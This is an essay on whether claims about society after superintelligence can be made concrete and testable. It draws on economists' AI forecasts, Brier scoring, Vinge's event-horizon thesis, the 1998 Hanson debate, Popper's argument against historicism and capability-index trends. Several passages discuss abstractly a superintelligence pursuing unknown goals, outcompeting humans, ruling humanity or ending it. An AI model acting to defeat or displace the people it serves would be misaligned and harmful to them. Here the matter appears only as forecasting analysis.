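# Describing society after superintelligence in testable terms

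## What a concrete and testable description would have to contain

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including research, planning, persuasion and management. People who expect it disagree about when it will arrive and whether anyone can control it. Another dispute is over whether people living before or during its arrival can make claims about social life afterwards that are definite enough to turn out wrong.

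Society after superintelligence was long a subject for philosophers and novelists, but legislators and engineers are already acting on pictures of it, so it matters whether anyone can check those pictures. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as the news site Common Dreams reported, and two members of Congress had by then introduced a bill to ban it. In *Handing over humanity*, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big labs, who took it as settled that a machine, with luck a benevolent one, would rule humanity permanently.

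### Where "after" begins

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires a system to outperform large groups of experts, not just the best individuals. For example, it would have to do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. An AI could outdo every living mathematician and still not meet this definition, so two people who both write "after superintelligence" may be describing different worlds.

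The transition is the period from today's AI systems to the point at which superintelligence shapes most large social outcomes, and it may be long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, distinguishes three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when products and workplaces use it; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance between states. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Most forecasting methods try to predict when a capability will first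 exist, and few try to predict the social change in dispute here.

### Four kinds of statement about the future

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, all things considered. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected predictions from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a proven record of accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist predicted that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s.

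The same economists also gave conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely or how large something will be if another event happens first. Their median growth forecast rose to 3.5% if AI progress is "rapid" by 2030, meaning that systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasters can give this figure without claiming that rapid progress will happen. On average, the economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, against 47.4% for moderate and 38.6% for slow progress.

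A little arithmetic connects the two kinds:

P(outcome) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome if that scenario happens)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a collapse in employment a 40% chance under rapid progress, 5% under moderate and 2% under slow. Weighted by the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios, the overall chance is 0.14 × 0.40 + 0.474 × 0.05 + 0.386 × 0.02, or about 9%. A newspaper that printed the 40% without its condition would overstate the person's prediction more than fourfold. If rapid progress never comes, the 40% can't be tested.

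It would be natural to suppose that people disagree about the later society mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found otherwise. When they broke down the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes, most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress. So the question of what comes after has content of its own, and settling the timing would not settle it. (Their rapid scenario does stop some way short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, so this is evidence from the near edge of the territory.)

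An exploratory scenario describes one of several paths, which together are meant to cover the range of possibilities. The Centre for Future Generations laid out five such paths for advanced AI, varying the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. In "The Plateau", for example, models improve but keep failing at basic reasoning. At least four of the five will not happen even if the set is excellent, so the number of misses doesn't measure its quality.

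Recommendations can look like forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a dated, step-by-step story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but its earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast in much the same format. "Governments won't do that" is a fair objection to the plan's feasibility, but it doesn't show that the plan is a bad one.

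### One vague claim, made testable

Elon Musk told an investment forum in Washington that "work will be optional" (Fortune, 2026). He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard when the shop sells them. On timing, he said "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). The plain version of his claim is that people will no longer need to work.

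The claim as it stands is too vague for evidence to contradict it. A supporter could say it is already true, because more than a third of American adults neither have a job nor look for one, since they are retired, studying, ill, caring for someone or living on savings. A critic could still call it false in 2090 by pointing to a single nurse who works to pay a mortgage.

A testable description needs a quantity, such as the labour force participation rate, which is the share of people who have a job or are actively looking for one. The US rate was 62.6% in 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey by Karger and colleagues. A claim that this rate will fall below 40% could not be met just by some people not needing to work. The threshold matters too. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist expects the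 rate to fall to 55% by 2050, but attributes only about half of that fall to AI. If the threshold were 57%, for example, ordinary ageing could cause much of the fall needed to meet it, and that part would be wrongly attributed to AI.

The description must also specify a population. Karger and colleagues use US residents aged 16 and over, excluding active-duty soldiers and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Once the population is fixed, nobody can defend the claim by pointing only to heirs or to a small state with a large oil fund. However, a claim limited to US residents doesn't cover people in Lagos or Dhaka.

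The description would have to name a specific month, such as January 2050, which allows a few more years than Musk asked for. A forecaster who says "or something like that" can postpone the date forever.

The description has to state its condition, which is that AI progress turns out to be rapid. Otherwise, if the predicted number turns out wrong, a supporter can always reply that the AI was never good enough. Somebody also has to decide whether the condition held. Karger and colleagues ask respondents to imagine a panel of experts who choose the best-fitting scenario at the end of 2030. Even if the condition holds and the prediction comes true, that doesn't establish that AI was the cause, because a generous pension reform might also lead office workers to leave their jobs.

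Last, the description has to name its data source, which here is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure as it appears in the public database FRED. This prevents an argument in 2050 about whose survey counts. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter 0% if the question stopped making sense, for example if the population had fallen to zero. That rule is reasonable for a survey, but 0% is below 40%, so under the same rule human extinction would count as a success for the claim that people will no longer need to work. The claim should therefore also say what happens if the statistics stop, especially since the Forecasting Research Institute notes that some respondents doubted the United States would still exist in a radically changed world.

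The whole thing now reads:

> If a panel of experts judges at the end of 2030 that AI progress has been rapid, the Bureau of Labor Statistics will report a US labour force participation rate below 40% for January 2050. The claim is void if the Bureau no longer publishes the rate.

This is checkable, but participation measures what people do, while Musk spoke of what they *need* to do. If millions keep their jobs for pleasure, like his backyard gardeners, the testable claim would fail even though Musk was right. The rate could also stay the same during mass unemployment, because people who lose their jobs and keep looking still count as part of the labour force.

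*'Human Employment Will Go Away'*, in IBTimes UK, quotes Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who gave it as his personal view that nearly everyone will become "permanently unemployable" and live on government welfare. If those people eventually stop looking for work, Lin's forecast and Musk's produce the same participation rate. Real median household income, which Karger and colleagues also ask about, would help to tell the two apart. It includes cash benefits and was $80,610 in 2023. Musk's forecast requires a comfortable median income as well as very low participation, while Lin's is compatible with whatever a government chooses to pay.

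### Keeping score

Once a claim is testable, people can assign probabilities to it and compare how accurate they were. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

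The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating their honest belief. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

This kind of scoring can turn a disagreement about whether work will become optional into a bet. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%, which leaves at most a 10% chance of a rate below 40%. If someone who expects work to become optional puts that chance at 80% and an economist puts it at 10%, they score 0.04 and 0.81 respectively if the rate falls below 40%, and 0.64 and 0.01 if it doesn't.

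One bet proves little, though, because even a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. It takes many resolved questions to tell skill from luck, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Adding more claims about the later society helps less than one would hope, because the claims tend to be right or wrong together. Thirty statements about a world without jobs amount to far fewer than thirty independent tests.

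### Three ways to fail

"Work will be optional" is too vague to check, so the fact that nobody has refuted it is not evidence that it is true. "Human employment will go away" has the same problem. Lin expects superhuman AI around the end of 2027, but he also expects a delay of unstated length before businesses can replace their workers.

A description can also be checkable and false, which is a much better way to fail because people learn from it. The median economist expects participation of 59.1% at the beginning of 2030 under rapid progress. If progress is rapid and the Bureau publishes 63% or 48%, economists will know they misjudged something, and roughly by how much.

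Some claims can be checked only when the answer no longer helps, and this failure is the hardest to repair. Karger and colleagues asked what six policies, among them retraining and a universal basic income, would do to participation in 2050 if the United States adopted them by the end of 2026. The question is precise, and the Bureau may well supply the answer, but only some 23 years after the vote. Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also work poorly for such questions because few people want to tie up their money for decades. An earlier date makes the answer useful again, but the claim may then describe the transition rather than the society that follows it.

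### The positions

The event-horizon thesis, which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made famous, is that what follows superintelligence is unpredictable in a way that earlier technological change was not. Another argument against trying to describe the later society is that it will depend on discoveries and concepts that nobody has yet, and describing a discovery in advance would mean already having made it. Others think a partial description is possible now, because physics and economics constrain minds of any intelligence. Some people write detailed scenarios because they think a specific story is useful even if it proves wrong, since it exposes gaps that general talk conceals. Those who argue for a waystation, or "viatopia", would describe only an intermediate state of society that is on track for a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be.

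## The argument that greater intelligence makes the future unpredictable

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030 (Vinge 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He called the event "the Singularity" and described it as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

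### What Vinge argued

Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and Vinge reckoned that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that could do this at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. They would also design still smarter machines, each generation in less time than the last.

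But speed alone wouldn't make the result hard to understand. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and so has a year to plan for every 32 seconds of theirs. An ordinary person can guess that he will talk his way out. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak sort, and that the best guesses about the world after superintelligence would come from thinking about the strong sort.

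His evidence that the future had already become hard to see came from his fellow science-fiction writers, who try to write specific stories about what technology will do. He reported that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings who were no longer human.

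This is some evidence, since few people had tried harder to describe such a world. But a novelist, unlike a forecaster, needs characters readers can follow. Damien Sullivan argued in the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that if humans dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, writers would have no stories to tell, while an economist might record only a modest rise in GNP.

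Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the Singularity, but he still made several claims about the future. Strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and they would copy and merge parts of themselves. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds would no longer apply. Humanity might die out, or minds of roughly human ability might survive as components doing signal processing.

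Vinge's writing conflates two claims. Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory, quotes an older passage of his in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*. The passage describes a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", after which the world passes beyond human understanding. The need for new models would not rule out describing the later society, because somebody might build them. Only the claim that the world will be beyond understanding would rule it out, because then nobody now alive could build such models.

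### The thesis step by step

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted talk about the Singularity into three schools. He called Vinge's "the Event Horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. The online post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* gives his wording of that school's strong claim: you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

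Written out in full, with a step that usually goes unstated, the argument is:

1. Predicting what a mind will choose takes a mind at least as capable.
2. A superintelligence is more capable than we are.
3. So we cannot predict what a superintelligence will choose.
4. Its choices will settle most of what happens in society.
5. So we cannot predict what society will be like.

The usual defence of the opening premise comes from chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, as the timeline in *Chess and Informatics* records. Arbital argues that if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have known its exact moves in advance, even though they had written the program.

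A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that the programmers could have worked through the program by hand on paper. In principle they could, but the programmer Hal Finney wrote in the 1998 posts that Deep Blue could examine billions of positions, and a person checking one a second would need almost 32 years for the first billion. Given several lifetimes, a programmer working this way would be as capable as Deep Blue, but far too slow to predict its next move before it was played. So the objection mostly shows that the premise needs a time limit.

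The chess argument also supports only a weaker claim than the thesis. Someone who could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves could play at its level, so a weaker player must fail to predict some of them. He may still predict others. When Deep Blue has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can name it, and a beginner will often guess correctly that it will recapture after losing its queen. To get from "some of a superintelligence's choices will surprise us" to "we cannot predict what society will be like", a defender of the thesis would have to show that the surprising choices determine the things people are asking about.

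### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* how he invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list for two weeks in September 1998. Vinge found the result interesting because this group mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas in his experience people mostly doubted that a machine could match a human mind at all.

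The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out how strong that claim is. It means that knowledge of the later world cannot be had, and if so, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good version of it, because nobody can tell what present actions would lead to. A belief can be paralysing and still be true, so this doesn't refute the thesis. It does cause trouble for Vinge, who had written in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions and make things turn out less badly. (He had admitted in the next breath that the right nudge might not be clear.)

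The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is predictable if some outcomes deserve more probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability. Calling the future totally unpredictable is therefore an extravagant claim, because it means giving every possible future the same probability. Nielsen expected physics and computer science to rule out some futures. He was much less sure about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in a society that already exists.

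Nielsen also doubted that superintelligence would decide everything that people care about. He wrote that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, and that humans have not displaced bacteria. Vinge agreed that humans do not dominate bacteria. Max More, another commentator, thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so the change would take years. However, if "after superintelligence" means the time when superintelligence shapes most large social outcomes, its choices determine most of those outcomes by definition. Nielsen and More are then disputing whether that time will come soon, or at all.

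Hanson, who believes that ordinary economics can forecast a good deal about such a world, criticized a comparison Vinge liked, that posthumans are to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and can grasp nearly anything that someone explains in enough detail. Groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson conceded that the best account of new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us. Karl Popper based a different argument on the same obstacle, that some concepts have yet to be developed.

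Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals and drew a more hopeful lesson from it. A butterfly has no theory of human society, but it has a crude inborn model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and the model works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans with models no richer than that. Finney concluded that we might predict some of what posthumans do, at the level of detail that our own models can represent. That seems right but only modestly reassuring, since a cockroach's model is good enough for finding food in a kitchen but would be useless for predicting whether the owner is about to sell the house.

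### Why this change and not earlier ones?

Everyone agrees that the distant future is hard to predict, so the event-horizon thesis has to claim something more. Hanson (1998) specified the extra claim in *Re: The Singularity*, a post from that July. A forecast made at time A about a later time B gets harder as the gap between A and B grows, whatever the dates. The thesis requires a special time S, such that a forecast made before S about a time after S is harder than the length of the gap alone would explain. When a correspondent told him that a posthuman whose actions the correspondent could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson replied that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible.

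Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who was on Hanson's list of 34 but not among the thirteen who commented, later objected more bluntly. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is already a rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather. He added that few people in the early 1950s foresaw how the sexual revolution would change daily life over the next two decades, and that hardly anyone in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read. People lived through those changes without any break in history.

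A reader replied on Szabo's blog that markets and weather are far from wholly unpredictable. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and their swings follow known statistical patterns. Climate scientists disagree over a few degrees of warming, but none of them thinks a million degrees is possible. The reply is correct, but it supports Szabo's position more than Vinge's, because someone can be very bad at predicting tomorrow's prices and still know useful things about the next thirty years.

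Szabo's examples don't address Vinge's reason for expecting superintelligence to be different, which is that all the earlier surprises came from human minds. People in the 1440s could not foresee mass literacy, but people who lived with it centuries later understood it easily. Vinge expected a change that unaided humans could not follow even while it was happening. That would be new, and we can't tell from past surprises whether it will happen.

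### How far Vinge retreated

Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that human minds are general enough to understand higher ones. He described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinary intuition because vast unconscious processing would feed into its decisions. He reduced his position to the claims that continued technical progress will plausibly create superhuman intelligence and that this intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

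In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (7 September 1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable" and turned to how fast the change would come.

That report accurately describes the view Vinge was prepared to defend, but makes his own belief sound a little milder than it was. In his reply to Hanson, Vinge called the mild version "still very credible" but wrote that his intuition continued to support the strong one. On 19 September, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, he rejected the milder word "horizon" because it suggested a change like earlier technological ones, to which people had adapted. He thought the coming change would be more like the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. Orban, who interviewed Vinge ten years later, in 2008, writes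 in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he was still describing a future that becomes difficult for people to comprehend.

By 16 September Hanson had given up on the discussion. He wrote "O.K. Uncle" and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. "Qualitatively less understandable" is harder to test than "completely unknowable", which one correct forecast would refute. The weaker claim has no quantity or date, and Vinge named no subject that people would stop understanding first. Hanson's special time S suggests a testable version of it, in which ten-year forecasts that cross S will score worse than those that don't, by some stated amount.

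### Predicting the winner without the moves

In 1998, Yudkowsky was among the commentators closest to Vinge, writing that he could not model the Singularity. He and Nate Soares now answer the event-horizon thesis with their own chess example. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a match against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than either of them. They could not predict its moves without being at least as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would win.

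Elo ratings put numbers on this. A player's rating goes up or down with results against other rated players. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For two equal players, *D* is 0 and *E* is 0.5. For a gap of 800 points, *E* = 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99 points from 100 games. The formula uses only the rating gap, so it can't predict which of the 20 legal first moves White will play. A spectator who can only guess at the opening move can still forecast the result of such a game almost perfectly.

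Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, which is what the Elo formula gives for a gap of about 58 points. Six games are far too few to measure strength, so this figure is only illustrative. With a gap that small, a spectator would have struggled to predict either the winner or the moves. As the gap grows, the result gets easier to predict, even though the moves get harder. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI acting in the real world. They think a smarter AI's actions will be harder to predict, but that it will be easier to predict that the AI will achieve its goals.

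As they acknowledge in a footnote, it is odd to be sure of the result but unsure of the moves, since the moves fully determine the result. A club player who forecasts a game against Stockfish by guessing both sides' moves as well as he can will predict an even match, because he has in effect played himself. He knows this forecast is wrong, because Stockfish finds consequences of the rules that he has missed. When it makes a move that surprises him, he should conclude that the move is probably stronger than it looks. He can therefore expect the surprises to favour Stockfish without knowing what they will be.

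The argument therefore fails where it moves from unpredictable choices to an unpredictable society. Even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will choose, somebody may be able to predict the effects of its choices.

### What the chess reply leaves open

Everyone knows Stockfish's goal, because the rules of chess define winning. Suppose a spectator didn't know it, and thought the program was equally likely to be set to win or to lose. A program that strong could lose to a beginner nearly every time if set to lose, so the spectator's forecast of its score would be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The formula gives the same score for two equal players, so knowing about the 800-point advantage wouldn't help the spectator predict the result.

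The same sum applies to a superintelligence, with its possible goals weighted as the scenarios for AI progress were in the employment example. A highly capable system nearly always achieves its goal, which pushes the probability of an outcome under any one goal towards 0 or 1. The goal itself remains uncertain. The prediction "It will achieve its aims" is also untestable until someone states the aims in advance, because anyone can look at the later society and declare that this was what the superintelligence wanted.

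Bostrom suggested in 1998 that a superintelligence's goals might be knowable, because the people who create it can influence its values. One could then forecast the later world by asking what its makers will want, though he noted that this assumes they make no serious mistake. He also recognised that knowing the goal might not be enough. If a superintelligence set out to maximise pleasure throughout the universe, someone would still have to work out what arrangement of matter does that. Similarly, a spectator who knows that Stockfish will win a chess game doesn't know where the pieces will stand at the end. Questions about social life, such as who lives with whom or what people do all day, are usually more like questions about the final position than about who wins.

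Chess also has at most one winner. A society may contain several superintelligences of similar strength, and between equals the formula gives 0.5. Instead of fighting until one wins, they might trade, merge or divide things up, and each could get most of what it wants. If all of them were far stronger than all of us, we could predict that humans would lose any direct contest, but not which system would come out ahead, what bargain the systems would strike, or whether a contest with humans would take place at all.

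Forecasters can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its goals. If a behaviour is at least 95% likely under every plausible goal, it is at least 95% likely overall, whatever the probability of each goal, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term. For example, a spectator can expect a strong chess player to protect the queen without knowing the player's plan, because almost any plan goes better with a queen. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because more matter and energy help with nearly any aim. This prediction is definite and could turn out wrong, but it would be equally true whether people on Earth were living comfortably without work or there were no people left.

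## The argument from discoveries and concepts that do not yet exist

Vinge's argument depends on a gap between human minds and better ones. The philosopher Karl Popper had already published an argument that applies to any society that is still learning, in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the view that social science should find the laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper had the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

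### Popper's argument

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there cannot be a theory of history that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of economic conditions must accept the first premise. He called the second premise the decisive step, and defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery now, with good grounds for believing it, would already have made that discovery.

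Popper also gave a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can calculate its own future results. Roughly, if the predictor finishes the calculation today, it already has the result, so the result is not a future one. If it finishes only when the result would have arrived anyway, it has predicted nothing. He extended the proof to groups of predictors working together and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

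The proof assumes people either have a piece of knowledge or lack it, but forecasters assign probabilities. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. A forecaster in 1980 could have said in some detail what physicists might find and given it a fair chance. Popper held that scientists make bold guesses and then try to refute them, so some future knowledge is already in print as a guess. His argument is strongest for discoveries that nobody has guessed yet.

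The argument also isn't specific to superintelligence. If it rules out describing society in 2060 from 2026, it rules out describing 1991 from 1957 just as firmly. It therefore gives no direct support to the event-horizon thesis, which holds that this change is unlike earlier ones. But suppose AI systems make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years. A ten-year forecast would then depend on as much unknown knowledge as a hundred-year forecast used to, and would be about as hard. That would meet Hanson's requirement that forecasts become harder than the number of years alone would explain, even if everyone could understand the result.

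### What Popper exempted

Popper accepted some kinds of social prediction. In the same preface he wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Elsewhere in the book he distinguishes forecasting a typhoon from saying how to build a shelter that will withstand one. He wanted social science to make more predictions of the second kind. One of his examples is that a country cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and also reduce the cost of living.

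He also allowed some long-range forecasts. In a 1948 lecture, he explained that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is nearly isolated and repeats itself. A society that keeps learning doesn't repeat itself in that way.

The exemption for conditional predictions is important here because so many claims about the later society are conditional. It may even cover some of the theories Popper criticized. Mises Wire, a libertarian economics site, mentions the objection that Marx never made the unconditional predictions Popper attacked, because he described tendencies that other forces could hold back.

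But Popper had in mind claims whose conditions specify what matters to the result, as the strength of the wind does for a shelter, not every claim that begins with "if". In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' higher growth forecast for the late 2040s assumes only that AI progress is rapid by 2030. That condition specifies how capable the systems are in 2030, but not what anyone discovers with them over the next fifteen years. Popper could fairly have said that much of the forecast still depends on knowledge nobody has.

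### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Alasdair MacIntyre, in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), made the argument more vivid. He imagined two people in the Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later. To predict an invention you have to say what it is, and MacIntyre thought that saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

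The argument works for the wheel because the idea was most of the achievement. People described other inventions long before they could build them. Writers described voyages to the Moon for centuries before anyone knew how to get there. Someone in the Stone Age could likewise have predicted that people would one day find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction describes what the wheel does without explaining how it works. It is vague, but a careful forecaster could have made it precise by stating a weight, a distance and a number of people.

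"An AI will outperform every living mathematician" and "a drug will halve deaths from Alzheimer's disease" are both predictions of this sort. Someone can make either prediction without first inventing the AI or the drug.

MacIntyre listed three other sources of unpredictability. People who have not yet made a decision cannot predict it or anything that depends on it. In conflict and bargaining, each side tries to guess what the other will do while hiding its own plans. Trivial accidents can also have large effects, and his examples include the cold Napoleon supposedly had at Waterloo. None of these requires a new concept, and all would presumably remain in a world with several superintelligences.

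Still, MacIntyre thought much of social life was predictable. People keep to timetables because they have to coordinate with each other. Statisticians know that some things happen more often in winter without always knowing why. The statistical example suggests a way around his argument about the wheel, because people can sometimes predict things they can't explain.

### Predicting how much without predicting what

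A life insurer with 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying in the coming year, can expect about 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time. The insurer can't say which customers will die. Similarly, a forecaster might predict how fast discoveries will come, or their combined effect, without being able to describe any of them.

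AI research offers a recent case. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best model in December 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1. From data up to that month, the top score was rising by about 15 points a year. Someone who simply extended that rate over the 266 days to 3 September 2026 would have predicted

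155.1 + 15 × 266/365 ≈ 166

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra that day, and it scored 167. Making this forecast did not require knowing what OpenAI's researchers would change between the two models. Popper's second premise is therefore true of the content of their discoveries, but false of how much progress they produced.

One good forecast could be luck, so the expected size of the error matters. Epoch AI has since published a slightly slower trend of 14 points a year, which gives 165.3 for the same date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. This is an easier test because the trend uses models released up to June 2026, only three months before the forecast date. The interval is still nearly 9 points wide, more than seven months of progress at that rate.

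The case looks much less favourable to forecasters if they start earlier. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, models without this technique improved by only 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that trend from September 2024 would have expected a top score of about 145 two years later. The actual score was 22 points higher, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

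The content of a discovery can change the rate of later ones. The insurer's calculation assumes that one customer's death doesn't alter another's chances, so it would fail badly in an epidemic. Forecasts of research can fail in the same way, because a new method can speed up work on everything else. A trend in the rate of discovery gives good forecasts until somebody finds such a method, and Popper's argument does apply to finding one. This matters especially for superintelligence, since a machine that does research better than people would itself be a discovery that changes the rate.

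### Why the index does not reach society

Even if the trend had held perfectly, we could infer little from it about how people will live, because the index measures performance on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

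Results on other tests of office work are better. GPT-6.2 Astra beat a leading rival by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional assignments, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On another test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Whether that is good enough to replace an analyst depends on how serious its mistakes are and who has to check for them, neither of which an index score measures.

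A more basic difficulty, which better tests would not remove, is that the social effects of a discovery depend on what the discovery is. A forecaster in 1945 might have correctly predicted that there would be two great scientific achievements in the next fifteen years, which turned out to be the hydrogen bomb and the contraceptive pill. Nobody could have worked out from the number alone that women would gain far more control over when to have children, or that governments would build shelters under their capitals.

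Some social quantities follow a steady trend even as the discoveries behind them change. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported that the highest female life expectancy in any country had risen by almost three months a year since 1840. Before 1950 most of the gain came from fewer deaths among the young, and afterwards from longer survival past 65. A forecaster in 1900 who extended the line would have predicted later records well without foreseeing discoveries such as penicillin.

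The life expectancy record is better evidence against Popper than the capability index, because it concerns something that matters in people's lives. But prediction works for life expectancy because many different discoveries push it in the same direction, and there is no similar trend for whether people marry or whom they obey. The record also comes entirely from a period in which humans did the research.

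### Lives that nobody has tried

Someone might predict a great deal about the later society and still have no idea whether it would be good to live in. L. A. Paul raised a similar problem about individual choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what people care about most. She argues that having a child usually does both.

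The standard theory of rational choice tells people to work out the expected value of each option:

expected value = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) × value of that outcome

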